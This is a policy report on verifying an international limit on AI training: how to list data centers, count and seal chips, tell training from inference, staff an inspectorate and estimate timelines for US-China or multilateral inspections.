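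General directories cover more sites in less depth. The Commission's consultants relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory, to count the data centers in each country, because governments had no count of their own. Operators submit most of the entries voluntarily, so the directory has gaps. Eunews (2026) reported that by August 2026 the directory listed almost 2,800 sites in the EU, about 600 more than the consultants had estimated the year before. New construction explains some of the increase, and better coverage may explain the rest.

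Estimates of total capacity are even less consistent. The directory's figure for the EU is 50.5 gigawatts, while the European Data Centre Association puts the computing capacity of European data centers at 14.8 gigawatts in 2025, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The two figures probably measure different things, since a site's total power supply can be much larger than what its computers use, and a directory may count capacity that a company has announced but not built. Negotiators would have to choose one definition before comparing a declaration with an inventory, to avoid early disputes over how to count capacity.

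### How long a national list would take

A government that had the legal power and a tested questionnaire could probably list its largest clusters in six to eight weeks. The American proposal allowed 30 days to respond and 14 for corrections, and at most 15 companies would have had to answer. Without that preparation, the same task would take more than four months, because the Commerce Department needed 88 days just to issue its survey. An unprepared government would narrowly miss a 120-day deadline even for the easiest part of the list. Adding chip counts should not take much longer for clusters this large, since companies keep careful track of equipment worth billions of dollars.

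Sites of around 500 kilowatts would take much longer. Twenty-one months after the EU passed the directive, about a third of its estimated data centers had reported, compared with about three-quarters in Germany, the best-prepared large country. An AI agreement would presumably have stronger enforcement and far more political attention than an energy rule. It could also skip data centers that have no AI chips, but someone would still have to contact every data center to find out which ones those are. Two to three years seems a reasonable guess for a nearly complete list, or perhaps one year in a country as well prepared as Germany.

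No government has tried to list clusters as small as 16 chips, the threshold in the draft AI agreement. A site could hold more than 40 such clusters and still fall below the European Union's reporting threshold. Officials would have to trace these clusters mainly through sales records, and perhaps later through chips that can report their own location. As a result, even a list filed on time would probably be incomplete.

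## What inspectors could confirm with tools that exist now

To check a state's list of clusters, inspectors could use cameras, seals, power meters and physical access to establish with high confidence how many chips each declared site holds, whether the chips stay there and whether they are switched off. They could learn much less about what running chips are computing, and even less about small undeclared clusters.

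### The site exists and has the declared size

Before anyone travels, analysts can use satellite images to confirm that a building exists and is roughly the declared size, as they do for Epoch AI's inventory. On site, inspectors can count the racks and read the ratings on the transformers.

Transformer ratings limit how many chips a site can run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. A site whose transformers can supply 60 megawatts can therefore run about 50,000 H100s at full power, however many racks it has. Inspectors have to look for generators and second grid connections, which would raise that limit. They also need to agree with the host on where the site ends, because a campus may have several buildings with different owners.

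The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers can check the amount and location of computing capacity today or in the near future. But a walk-through mainly shows what the building could hold. The racks might contain older chips, ordinary servers or nothing.

### The declared chips are present

Inspectors check the chips themselves by comparing serial numbers with the declared inventory. Reading 50,000 of them at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or swapped and inspectors check n chips, the chance of finding at least one discrepancy is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for sampled records of computations.

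The table applies the formula to a site that has declared 50,000 chips.

| Share missing or swapped | Number of chips | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | Almost 100% | About 60 |
| 1% | 500 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | About 3,000 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the site, so a cheater could remove more chips from a larger site at the same risk of being caught. One percent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, and by the figures in the 120-day draft agreement, 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10^24 operations in less than two weeks.

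How the team draws the sample matters as much as its size. Inspectors should choose the chips after they arrive, from a numbered plan of the racks, so that the host can't prepare those chips in advance. They should also spread the checks across many servers, for example by checking one chip in each of 300. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers also gives about 300 checks and is much quicker because the team opens fewer servers. But if someone has removed whole servers, this amounts to only 38 checks, and the chance of noticing a 1 percent loss falls to 32 percent.

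Software can display a chip's serial number without anyone opening the server, but the host controls that software and could fake the number. An H100 also contains a private key, a secret number that it can use to prove its identity, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. For now, inspectors would get a more reliable answer by opening the server, reading the label and running a short program that measures the chip's speed. An older chip or a dummy with a copied label would fail the speed test.

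Checking a good sample of the declared chips gives inspectors high confidence that the declared chips were there on the day of the visit. To find chips the host left off the list, inspectors need access to every room, including those the host calls storage.

### The chips have not left

A count can go out of date once the inspectors leave, so they install monitoring equipment. A seal on a server or cage shows whether somebody has opened it, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Cameras cover the racks and the doors. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the host's. They also think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough to guard the gates, as long as both sides can monitor them.

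Servers are easy to monitor with cameras because one with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. A single chip is much easier to carry out, but someone would first have to open a server in view of a camera to remove it.

Routine repairs cause inspectors more trouble than theft does. If 5 percent of the chips at a site with 50,000 failed each year, staff would remove about seven a day, and inspectors would have to match each one with a replacement and a record of what happened to the old chip. The simplest arrangement is to keep all failed chips in a locked cage on site until the next inspection.

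Cameras also fail, and it is hard to tell whether the cause was a bad cable or a deliberate act. The sensible response to a gap in the footage is a new random count. If the parties agree on that in advance, they can resolve a camera failure with a day of work and avoid a diplomatic crisis.

### The chips are switched off

Chips can't compute without power, so inspectors can verify a complete shutdown without knowing anything about the operator's software. They watch staff disconnect the racks, then seal the circuit breakers in the off position and leave cameras and power meters in place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches built into chips among the possible controls at data centers, but sealed breakers also keep the chips off, using equipment any electrician can supply.

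Power meters are useful because AI chips use a lot of electricity. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, or about 120 megawatts with servers and cooling included. If the whole site draws 12 megawatts, at most about 10,000 of the chips can be running at full power. Inspectors can check the power reading against the cooling system. Removing 70 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 1.7 tonnes of water per second, which a flow meter on the pipes would register.

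The limit is less strict than it looks, partly because operators can run chips at reduced power, and a chip at half power usually does more than half as much work. A meter at the substation also doesn't show how much of the power goes to chips rather than to pumps and lights. A site that is supposedly off might still draw 1 megawatt for security, lighting and ventilation. The same megawatt would run about 830 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^24 operations in two weeks. Inspectors should therefore cut and meter the power at the racks, and use the reading for the whole building only as a second check.

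Shutting chips down is the most reliable way to control what they do, but also the most expensive. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If they lose their value over five years, keeping them idle costs more than $600 million a year, not counting the work they would have done. Scher and Thiergart see a shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because AI may be supporting critical services by the time one happens.

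Nobody had found a way around this by late 2026. David (in Somerville) thinks a pause now would probably keep data centers off until better tools arrive, and the 120-day draft has a similar fallback. On this view, the state of the technology affects how much countries would have to give up for an early agreement more than whether they could reach one.

### The cluster is too poorly connected for large training

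A less drastic option is to divide the data center into pods of 128 chips with only slow links to the outside, as Scher and Thiergart propose. They estimated how slow those links would have to be, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights:

1. When many pods train one model together, each pod works out corrections to all the weights and shares them with the others. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes. A training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second.
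2. A pod that answers users exchanges only text with the outside. That requires at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Developers know ways to train with less communication. If pods share corrections only once every 100 steps and compress them a hundredfold, they need 10,000 times less, or about 13 megabytes a second.
4. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) leaves enough room for text, but makes even this economical kind of training about 100 times slower.

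Inspectors could verify the limit by tracing cables, checking the network switches and watching both with cameras. They might also require a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals. A major advantage of this method is that inspectors would not need to see any code, weights or data. Special switches would be more convenient, but Scher and Thiergart note that unplugging cables would work for a while.

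At 125 kilobytes a second, a pod would need 18 hours to send one compressed set of corrections, enough time to complete about 10,000 training steps. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, small models still trained well with up to 500 steps between exchanges, so the speed limit leaves some margin. However, loading the Llama model into a pod at that speed would take 75 days. The pods would therefore need a fast connection from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to watch those periods closely.

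At the speed assumed in the 120-day draft, a pod of 128 chips training by itself would reach 10^24 operations in about three months and 10^25 in about two and a half years. Pods of this size would therefore help enforce a limit of 10^25 operations but not the draft's limit of 10^24. Enforcing the draft's limit would require much smaller pods, which would run large models less efficiently.

Training over slow connections also keeps improving. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 participants around the world trained together, each with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, almost half of what the 120-day draft would ban. Covenant AI, the organization behind it, says the model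 performs competitively with centrally trained ones that used as much computing or more. The run suggests that negotiators should leave a wide safety margin when they set the limit on connection speed between pods, and should review the limit often, though it doesn't show that anyone could train across pods limited to 1 megabit a second, which is much slower than an ordinary office connection.

Limiting link speeds also becomes less effective as inference makes up more of training, because slow links barely affect inference. Scher and Thiergart raised this possibility in 2024. The limits would also interfere with some permitted work involving images and video, which take up far more data than text.

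### Why training is hard to tell from other work

Training and inference use the same chips to do mostly the same kind of arithmetic. Outside instruments can measure how much power a chip draws, how busy it is and how much data it exchanges. These measurements often differ between the two uses, but the operator writes the software and can change the pattern. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 percent of a chip's theoretical capacity and inference uses 20 percent. An operator who slowed training to make it look like inference would need twice as long, or twice as many chips. A company would be very reluctant to accept that, but a government that badly wanted the model might.

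Researchers have classified computing work from such measurements, but mostly on machines whose operators were not trying to fool them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart, and lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things that can be verified today or soon. The Board probably has in mind cooperative companies, which can easily show how they divide their chips, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

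Inspectors can get past this only by seeing the code or using equipment that both sides trust. Seeing the code may expose a model's design and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think could become as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. Trusted equipment would avoid that exposure, but it was not ready in late 2026.

### The site runs only existing models

An agreement might stop all training but let companies keep serving the models they already have. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes between checking that chips run only permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed restrictions. Lui considers the second arguably more demanding, and notes that the AI Futures Project's plan would start with inference alone and add verified training later. Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical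 and political bets on inference-only verification, but does not oppose work on it.

Inference is easier to check partly because it is repetitive. A large share of chips will probably run a small number of popular models, so inspectors could learn to recognize each model from external measurements. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can confirm that the chips are running a permitted model on harmless data, and record the power draw at the same time. After that, inspectors would need only the power readings, and would ask to see the code again if the readings stopped matching the recording.

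*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test in which a coil clipped around a power cable recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while idle, training a model or running one (inference). A program that had learned only from the permitted activities (idling and inference) raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

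These are very good results for a sensor that needs no access to code, but it would be hard to use at scale. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips, since a large training run would have to use thousands at once, but this approach would need testing.

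Kimpson also found a more basic weakness. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are making the original recording, the program can learn to accept training as normal and miss it later. An incomplete recording is less dangerous because it causes constant alarms, which are obvious. Inspectors therefore have to be certain what the chips are doing while they record, so they still need to see the code at least once for each type of work.

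Cryptography offers another approach. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances on proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. The operator commits to one model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic's researchers think such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. However, a proof covers only the responses that the operator presents. A chip used for secret training produces no responses, so inspectors would still have to account for any chip time the proofs don't cover.

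*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to narrow that gap. All data leaving the chips would pass through a checkpoint that keeps a tamper-evident record of it. Inspectors would pick outputs at random and ask the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less data from undeclared work the outputs could carry. Nobody has installed this design in a working data center.

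Even a perfect check would show inspectors only that a permitted model was running inference, not whether the developer was saving its output to train another model elsewhere. That output could include large amounts of text or solutions to thousands of practice problems.

### No training run exceeded a limit

If an agreement allows some training, inspectors have to show that no run exceeded the limit. They would start with all the computing the site could have done, subtract the work they had verified, and check whether the remainder was enough for a run over that limit.

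Fifty thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. If the limit is 10^25, a forbidden run would take up about 19 percent of that total, so inspectors have to verify at least 81 percent of the work to rule one out. If the limit is 10^24, they have to verify 98 percent. Over a full year, a forbidden run would take up only 1.6 percent of the total under the higher limit and 0.16 percent under the lower one. A patient cheater could also combine unverified time from several sites. Low limits are therefore very hard to enforce at large sites that stay in operation.

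With existing tools, inspectors would read the operator's logs and code, rerun samples of the work on the host's own machines, and talk to staff. All of these can help, but an operator can alter logs, and the host might rig its machines to produce the result it wants. Inspectors can start a reliable record on the day they arrive, but they depend on documents and people's memories for earlier training runs.

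Staff may be the best source of information about cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, which would depend on how many people know about the cheating. Under the sampling formula, if each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone does is 87 percent with 100 people but only 18 percent with ten. These numbers are rough illustrations, and the true chances could be much lower because colleagues share the same fears and loyalties.

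Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crime between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. A government that is cheating could stop employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person. If inspectors routinely interview many people in private, an informant doesn't stand out.

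### Physical access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. A person can count chips that cannot report their own location. An inspector in the control room can watch jobs start and read the code, which partly replaces a tamper-proof device that would record the same information. They conclude that, with enough political will, states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon.

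The case for relying on human inspectors is strongest for counting and guarding chips, where a trained person with a camera is as good as most of the proposed devices. It is weaker for checking computations, because a large data center runs far more jobs than anyone can read, and an inspector looking at a screen sees only what the host's software displays. Inspectors could choose jobs at random and insist on seeing them run from the beginning, but they would need to be very good engineers.

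Giving inspectors access also creates the risk of leaks that the technology is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code might have to live on site, with temporary limits on contact with their home country. They add that the field moves so fast that the secrets might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. A company might tolerate this arrangement if its government has decided that the alternative is worse, but an intelligence agency would find it much harder to accept.

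Engineers are trying to reduce the access that governments would have to grant, with designs such as the one in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. States could begin with intrusive inspections and relax them as the new devices prove reliable.

### No undeclared cluster exists

Inspectors can't confirm that a country has no undeclared data centers by visiting the declared ones. Weapons inspectors struggled with the same kind of problem for years in Iraq and Syria. At best, inspectors can establish that a large hidden cluster is very unlikely.

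Satellites work well for the biggest sites. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to hide. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states could quite possibly detect and monitor every relevant data center as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think the search may be effective above about 50,000 chips.

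Below that, satellites quickly become less useful. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. By a 2023 estimate, around 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and any of them could hold such a cluster. From above, a hall of AI chips looks much like a hall of ordinary servers. Each year, new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, by the estimate that Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing capacity would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

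Sales records help more with small clusters, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. But if a country should have five million chips and the records are off by 1 percent, inspectors can't tell whether 50,000 chips are missing or the paperwork is wrong.

Informants and intelligence agencies can sometimes find what the records miss, but this isn't guaranteed. A lack of evidence is more reassuring when many people would have had to know about any concealment and several independent methods have found nothing.

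### Confidence in each claim

The ratings in the table are rough judgments. They assume a host that lets inspectors into declared sites but may be trying to cheat.

| Claim | Methods available now | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists and has the declared size | Satellite images, a walk-through, transformer and cooling ratings | Very high |
| The declared chips are present | Serial number and speed checks on a random sample | High if at least 1% are missing or swapped, lower for smaller gaps |
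| The chips have not left | Seals, cameras, gate checks and repeat counts | High while the monitoring is unbroken |
| The chips are switched off | Sealed breakers, meters at the racks, cameras | Very high |
| The cluster is too poorly connected for large training | Slow links between small groups of chips, cable checks, cameras | Fairly high for limits well above what one group can reach alone, but likely to fall as training methods improve |
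| The site runs only existing models | Code review on site, then power readings | Low without access to code, moderate with it |
| No training run exceeded a limit | Logs, code review, supervised re-runs, staff interviews | Moderate for high limits with deep access, low otherwise |
| No undeclared cluster exists | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records, informants, intelligence | Fairly high above about 100,000 chips, low below a few thousand |

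## How long declarations, inspectors and access rules would take for AI data centers

In an emergency, the United States and China could probably get inspectors into each other's largest AI data centers two to six months after deciding to, and visit about 100 of them within a year. A bilateral treaty negotiated in calmer conditions would take two and a half to four years to reach full coverage, and a new international agency would take seven years or more. These estimates are based on the precedents, not on a published plan, and they depend heavily on how much the inspectors want to see.

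Inspection technology is not the main delay if the aim is to count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. They call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

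### Declarations: a few large sites and a long tail

A government has few companies to ask about the largest clusters. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Judging by the 2024 US survey, an unprepared government would still need more than four months.

The table extends the estimate to smaller clusters, using Europe's energy reporting as the main guide. A prepared government is one that already has the legal power and a tested questionnaire.

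| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Main way to find them | Prepared government | Unprepared government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Ask about a dozen companies, check satellite images | 2 months | 4–5 months |
| 1,000–10,000 | Ask every sizable data center operator | About 1 year | 2–3 years |
| 100–1,000 | Trace sales records, interview suppliers | 2 years or more | 3 years or more |
| 16–100 | Sales records, informants, offers to buy chips | No reliable date | No reliable date |

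Scher and colleagues expect much faster work, with clusters above 1,000 under monitoring by day 10. A government that feared a catastrophe would certainly push harder than the EU did over energy statistics, so the times in the middle rows could be much shorter. The time in the last row probably wouldn't be, because there are many owners and some would be hiding. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright or offer subsidized electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings, which would at least give honest owners a reason to come forward.

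The sites that take longest to bring under the rules matter less because a few sites hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate this by fitting a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up most of the total, to data on existing AI supercomputers. The pattern could change if owners split their clusters to stay below the threshold.

Inspections shouldn't wait for a complete list of data centers. Even in 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of the 190 states under safeguards that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

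### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors follows from a simple formula:

inspectors = (sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector per year

Suppose that the largest clusters occupy 100 sites in the two countries, and that a team of six inspectors visits each site four times a year, for five days each time. The visits would take 100 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 12,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the two governments would need 120 inspectors in total.

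A count would take perhaps six inspectors five days. To detect a 1 percent loss with reasonable confidence, they would check about 300 chips, each in a different server. If two people take 20 minutes to open a server, read the label and run a speed test, three pairs would finish in a little over four working days, leaving most of a day for the tour and the seals.

The assumption of 100 field days is less certain. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels* reported more than 14,600 days in the field in 2021, plus 2,135 days in quarantine. Divided among about 275 inspectors, the field days come to about 53 each. The OPCW's early guideline was 120 days per inspector.

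| What changes | Calculation | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 × 4 × 6 × 5 ÷ 100 | 120 |
| Inspectors manage only 50 field days | 100 × 4 × 6 × 5 ÷ 50 | 240 |
| Cameras allow one visit a year | 100 × 1 × 6 × 5 ÷ 100 | 30 |
| Each visit takes 10 people 14 days | 100 × 4 × 10 × 14 ÷ 100 | 560 |
| The agreement covers 1,000 large sites | 1,000 × 4 × 6 × 5 ÷ 100 | 1,200 |
| Two inspectors are on duty at every site day and night | 100 sites × 2 posts × 5 people per post | 1,000 |

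The 14-day visits by 10 people match the upper end of what the IAEA Bulletin reports for a full inventory at a large nuclear facility, although the IAEA takes such inventories only once a year. The last row is instead based on filling one post around the clock, which takes about five people because a week has 168 hours and staff need time for leave and training.

Resident inspectors have a precedent in nuclear power. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two in every American commercial nuclear power plant, though not around the clock. Their draft agreement also gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips until better devices exist. A regime that relied on people to monitor how chips were used could therefore need about eight times as many inspectors as one that only counted chips.

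Smaller sites add little to the routine workload if inspectors visit only a random sample each year. If there are 1,000 smaller clusters and teams of four spend two days at one in ten of them each year, the visits take 800 inspector-days, or eight more inspectors. Visiting all 1,000 once, to check the initial declarations, would take 8,000 inspector-days.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also concludes that the workload would be manageable. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, about seven times the 400 visits in the example. Baker's formula for the number of chips to examine each year is F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N), where N is the total number of chips, M is the number needed for a serious violation, p is the desired chance of detection and F is the number of checks a year. If there are ten million chips and a violation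 needs 10,000 of them, one check a year with a 90 percent chance of detection requires a random sample of about 2,300 chips from the whole register.

An annual sample might not reveal the loss of 10,000 H100s until many months later, but by the draft agreement's figures, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day. Monthly checks would take about 27,600 examinations a year, so inspectors would rely on cameras and seals between counts. Baker calls the calculations extremely rough. They cover hardware inspections and exclude the staff needed to check what the chips have been computing.

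### Skills, and where to borrow them

Most of the team for a count could be data center technicians who can open servers, trace cables and read electrical diagrams. Each team would also need someone who can install seals and cameras, an interpreter, and a leader with experience of difficult hosts. Checking workloads requires engineers who can read training code and recognize when a log doesn't make sense.

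Some of these skills are much scarcer than others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a small share are core technical staff, while the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. An inspectorate could recruit 100 hardware technicians without much trouble, but it would find it much harder to recruit 20 people who understand frontier training.

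Data center operators have the most suitable staff, but an engineer on leave from one cloud company could learn a competitor's layout during an inspection. Retired staff and engineers from national laboratories would raise fewer objections. Security agencies could supply people within weeks who know how to detect tampering and conduct interviews, but the host would assume, perhaps correctly, that they were spying.

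The IAEA and the OPCW could lend a few people who know how to run an inspection, place seals and handle a dispute over access. The IAEA expects its own workload to keep growing, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving it AI duties as well. It might be better to borrow a dozen of its staff as instructors.

Normal IAEA recruitment would be far too slow. The agency receives about 250 applications a year and hires only 15 to 25 people, according to one of its articles, in Spanish (IAEA). At that rate, hiring 120 inspectors would take five to eight years. Its training is also small in scale. The course described in the IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) had 13 recruits and ended with an exercise at a working nuclear plant. The OPCW's 20-week first course is the better model for a new inspectorate.

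Pay will be a problem for the most specialized jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If 20 of the 120 inspectors earned $500,000 and the rest $130,000, salaries would still total only $23 million a year, less than 1 percent of the price of 100,000 H100s. The bigger problem is that an international organization would have to pay some inspectors several times as much as their colleagues, and perhaps more than its director.

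Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which already drives experienced people away. Under that limit, an inspectorate of 120 would have to replace about 17 people a year, roughly the number the IAEA hires. Turnover has some value in AI, because an engineer who left the industry seven years ago would have missed several generations of chips. Two-year secondments for software specialists and long careers for everyone else might work better than a single rule.

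Their third warning is that inspection protocols would need constant revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. Negotiators can prepare for this by leaving technical details out of the treaty text, since otherwise each new type of chip could require another ratification. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body update the methods for checking chip use.

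### National teams or an international inspectorate

Two governments could start sooner if they used their own inspectors, as governments usually have under bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Governments used their own inspectors for 95 percent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while an institution provided the inspectors for 47.4 percent of those in multilateral treaties.

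*Who Watches?*, by a second team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), uses the same database but counts 31 agreements. It found that 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms relied on the parties themselves. Of the mechanisms in multilateral agreements, 53 percent relied on the parties, 26 percent used a body that the treaty created, and 21 percent used an existing outside body.

Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and they show which mechanisms states chose, not how quickly or well those mechanisms worked. They count mechanisms, so a treaty with many kinds of inspection carries more weight. The bilateral figures probably reflect mainly the habits of Washington and Moscow. Still, the pattern makes sense, because two governments can arrange mutual visits without a headquarters, a budget committee or a director acceptable to everyone, whereas 100 governments could hardly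 all inspect each other.

Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors tend to get closer access to particular items. National teams would therefore suit a count of declared chips, and an institution might be better suited to investigating suspected undeclared sites. Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral oversight in the near term while governments prepare to set up an international inspectorate.

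Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national teams do. They would make continuous monitoring the main part of an AI regime and use visits as a backup. This would require fewer inspectors, as the table's row for one visit a year shows, but the parties would first have to agree on where to put the cameras.

### What the access rules have to settle

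The table lists the main questions for an AI site. The possible rules are suggestions, and governments would have to test them.

| Question | Why the host may object | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A large model can fit on one small drive | Inspectors never touch storage, and staff clear a server before opening it |
| Customer data | Contracts and privacy laws forbid disclosure | The operator moves customers' jobs elsewhere before a server is checked |
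| Inspectors' devices | A meter or laptop could contain a transmitter or malware | Inspectors bring two identical devices, and the host picks one to take apart |
| Cameras | They could record screens, staff and the layout | Fixed views of racks and doors, with screens covered |
| Network design | Competitors could copy it | Inspectors read the diagrams on site and take no copies |
| Military and intelligence sites | Their location or purpose may be secret | Separate rules, with a limit on how much computing power they may contain |
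| Choice of inspectors | Some may be spies | Lists approved in advance, with a limited number of refusals |
| Logs and code | They reveal how a company trains its models | Review in a sealed room, or by equipment that both sides trust |

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar compromises. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat write that a country can ask the IAEA to study a sensitive plant's design on the country's own premises instead of sending the documents to Vienna. The country can also have the agency draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive part of the plant, making it a "black box" that routine inspections normally skip. In a data center, inspectors could stay outside a similar closed-off room and measure the power and data going in. The room would have to be small, because one megawatt can power more than 800 H100s.

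Disputes over the choice of inspectors can arise long after everyone has agreed on the rules. In June 2024, the IAEA's Board called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of approval for several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2025). A limit on refusals would help, as would a rule that visits continue with substitutes during a dispute.

Military sites are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft's lighter access rules for sensitive facilities could look unfair. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice, which is easiest to do before the data center is built.

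### Why access may take the longest

Each government can list its own sites and train its own inspectors independently, but the two must agree on the access rules. Each rule also affects groups at home that can delay it. A rule about logs, for example, needs the consent of the AI companies, their customers' lawyers, the intelligence agencies and the government's negotiators. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

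Baker is more optimistic, because states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But Baker's argument assumes that engineers will first develop inspection methods that protect secrets. Showing an inspector a missile also seems easier than showing them an AI model, because an inspector who gets a few minutes with the wrong server might be able to copy the model's weights.

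How long the talks take depends on what the inspectors want to do. Rules for counting and sealing could take two to four months in an emergency, since inspectors don't need to read any data. The INF Treaty's negotiators settled the remaining practical details in about three months, although the treaty had already fixed the main rules. Negotiating regular access to logs and code would more plausibly take one to two years. Military sites could take longer, or stay closed. These are guesses, and even friendly governments can take far longer, as they did in Euratom's six years of nuclear negotiations.

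Governments could count chips at commercial sites under temporary rules while they negotiate the rest. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can later extend, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the superpowers opened their medium-range missile bases to inspectors before their long-range ones.

### Which steps can run in parallel

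Governments can do most of the tasks for a first inspection in parallel. The table shows rough times for a first round limited to counting chips at the largest sites. In the prepared case, both governments already have a roster of trained inspectors and a tested questionnaire, and have held trial inspections at home.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| List the largest sites | 4.5 months | 2 months |
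| Select and train the first inspectors | 5 months | 1 month |
| Agree on access rules for counting | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total if done one after another | 13.5 months | 5 months |
| Total if done in parallel | 5 months | 2 months |

Governments that hadn't prepared would wait longest for inspectors. Having a trained roster ready would save only about two weeks, because governments would then be waiting for the list of declared data centers. To save the full three months, they would need to have the declarations, inspectors and access rules ready sooner.

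Trial inspections would probably save the most time if the talks on access rules ran long. If the rules took 12 months to agree, the first inspection would be a year away however many inspectors were ready, and only shortening the talks would help. A government that has tried covering screens and clearing servers at one of its own data centers knows which secrets it can protect and which concessions it can make. Trials might also show that a proposed rule is unworkable before the other side has spent months defending it.

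### Three timelines

The timelines all start from the political decision. The ranges overlap because some milestones could fall on the same day.

| Milestone | US-China crash effort | Prepared bilateral regime | Multilateral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2–4 months | 12–24 months | 2–5 years |
| Legal entry into force | 2–5 months | 18–30 months | 4–8 years |
| First declarations | 2–5 months | 18–32 months | 4–8 years |
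| First inspection | 2–6 months | 20–33 months | 4–8 years |
| Routine coverage of all declared sites | 4–12 months | 30–45 months | 7–12 years |

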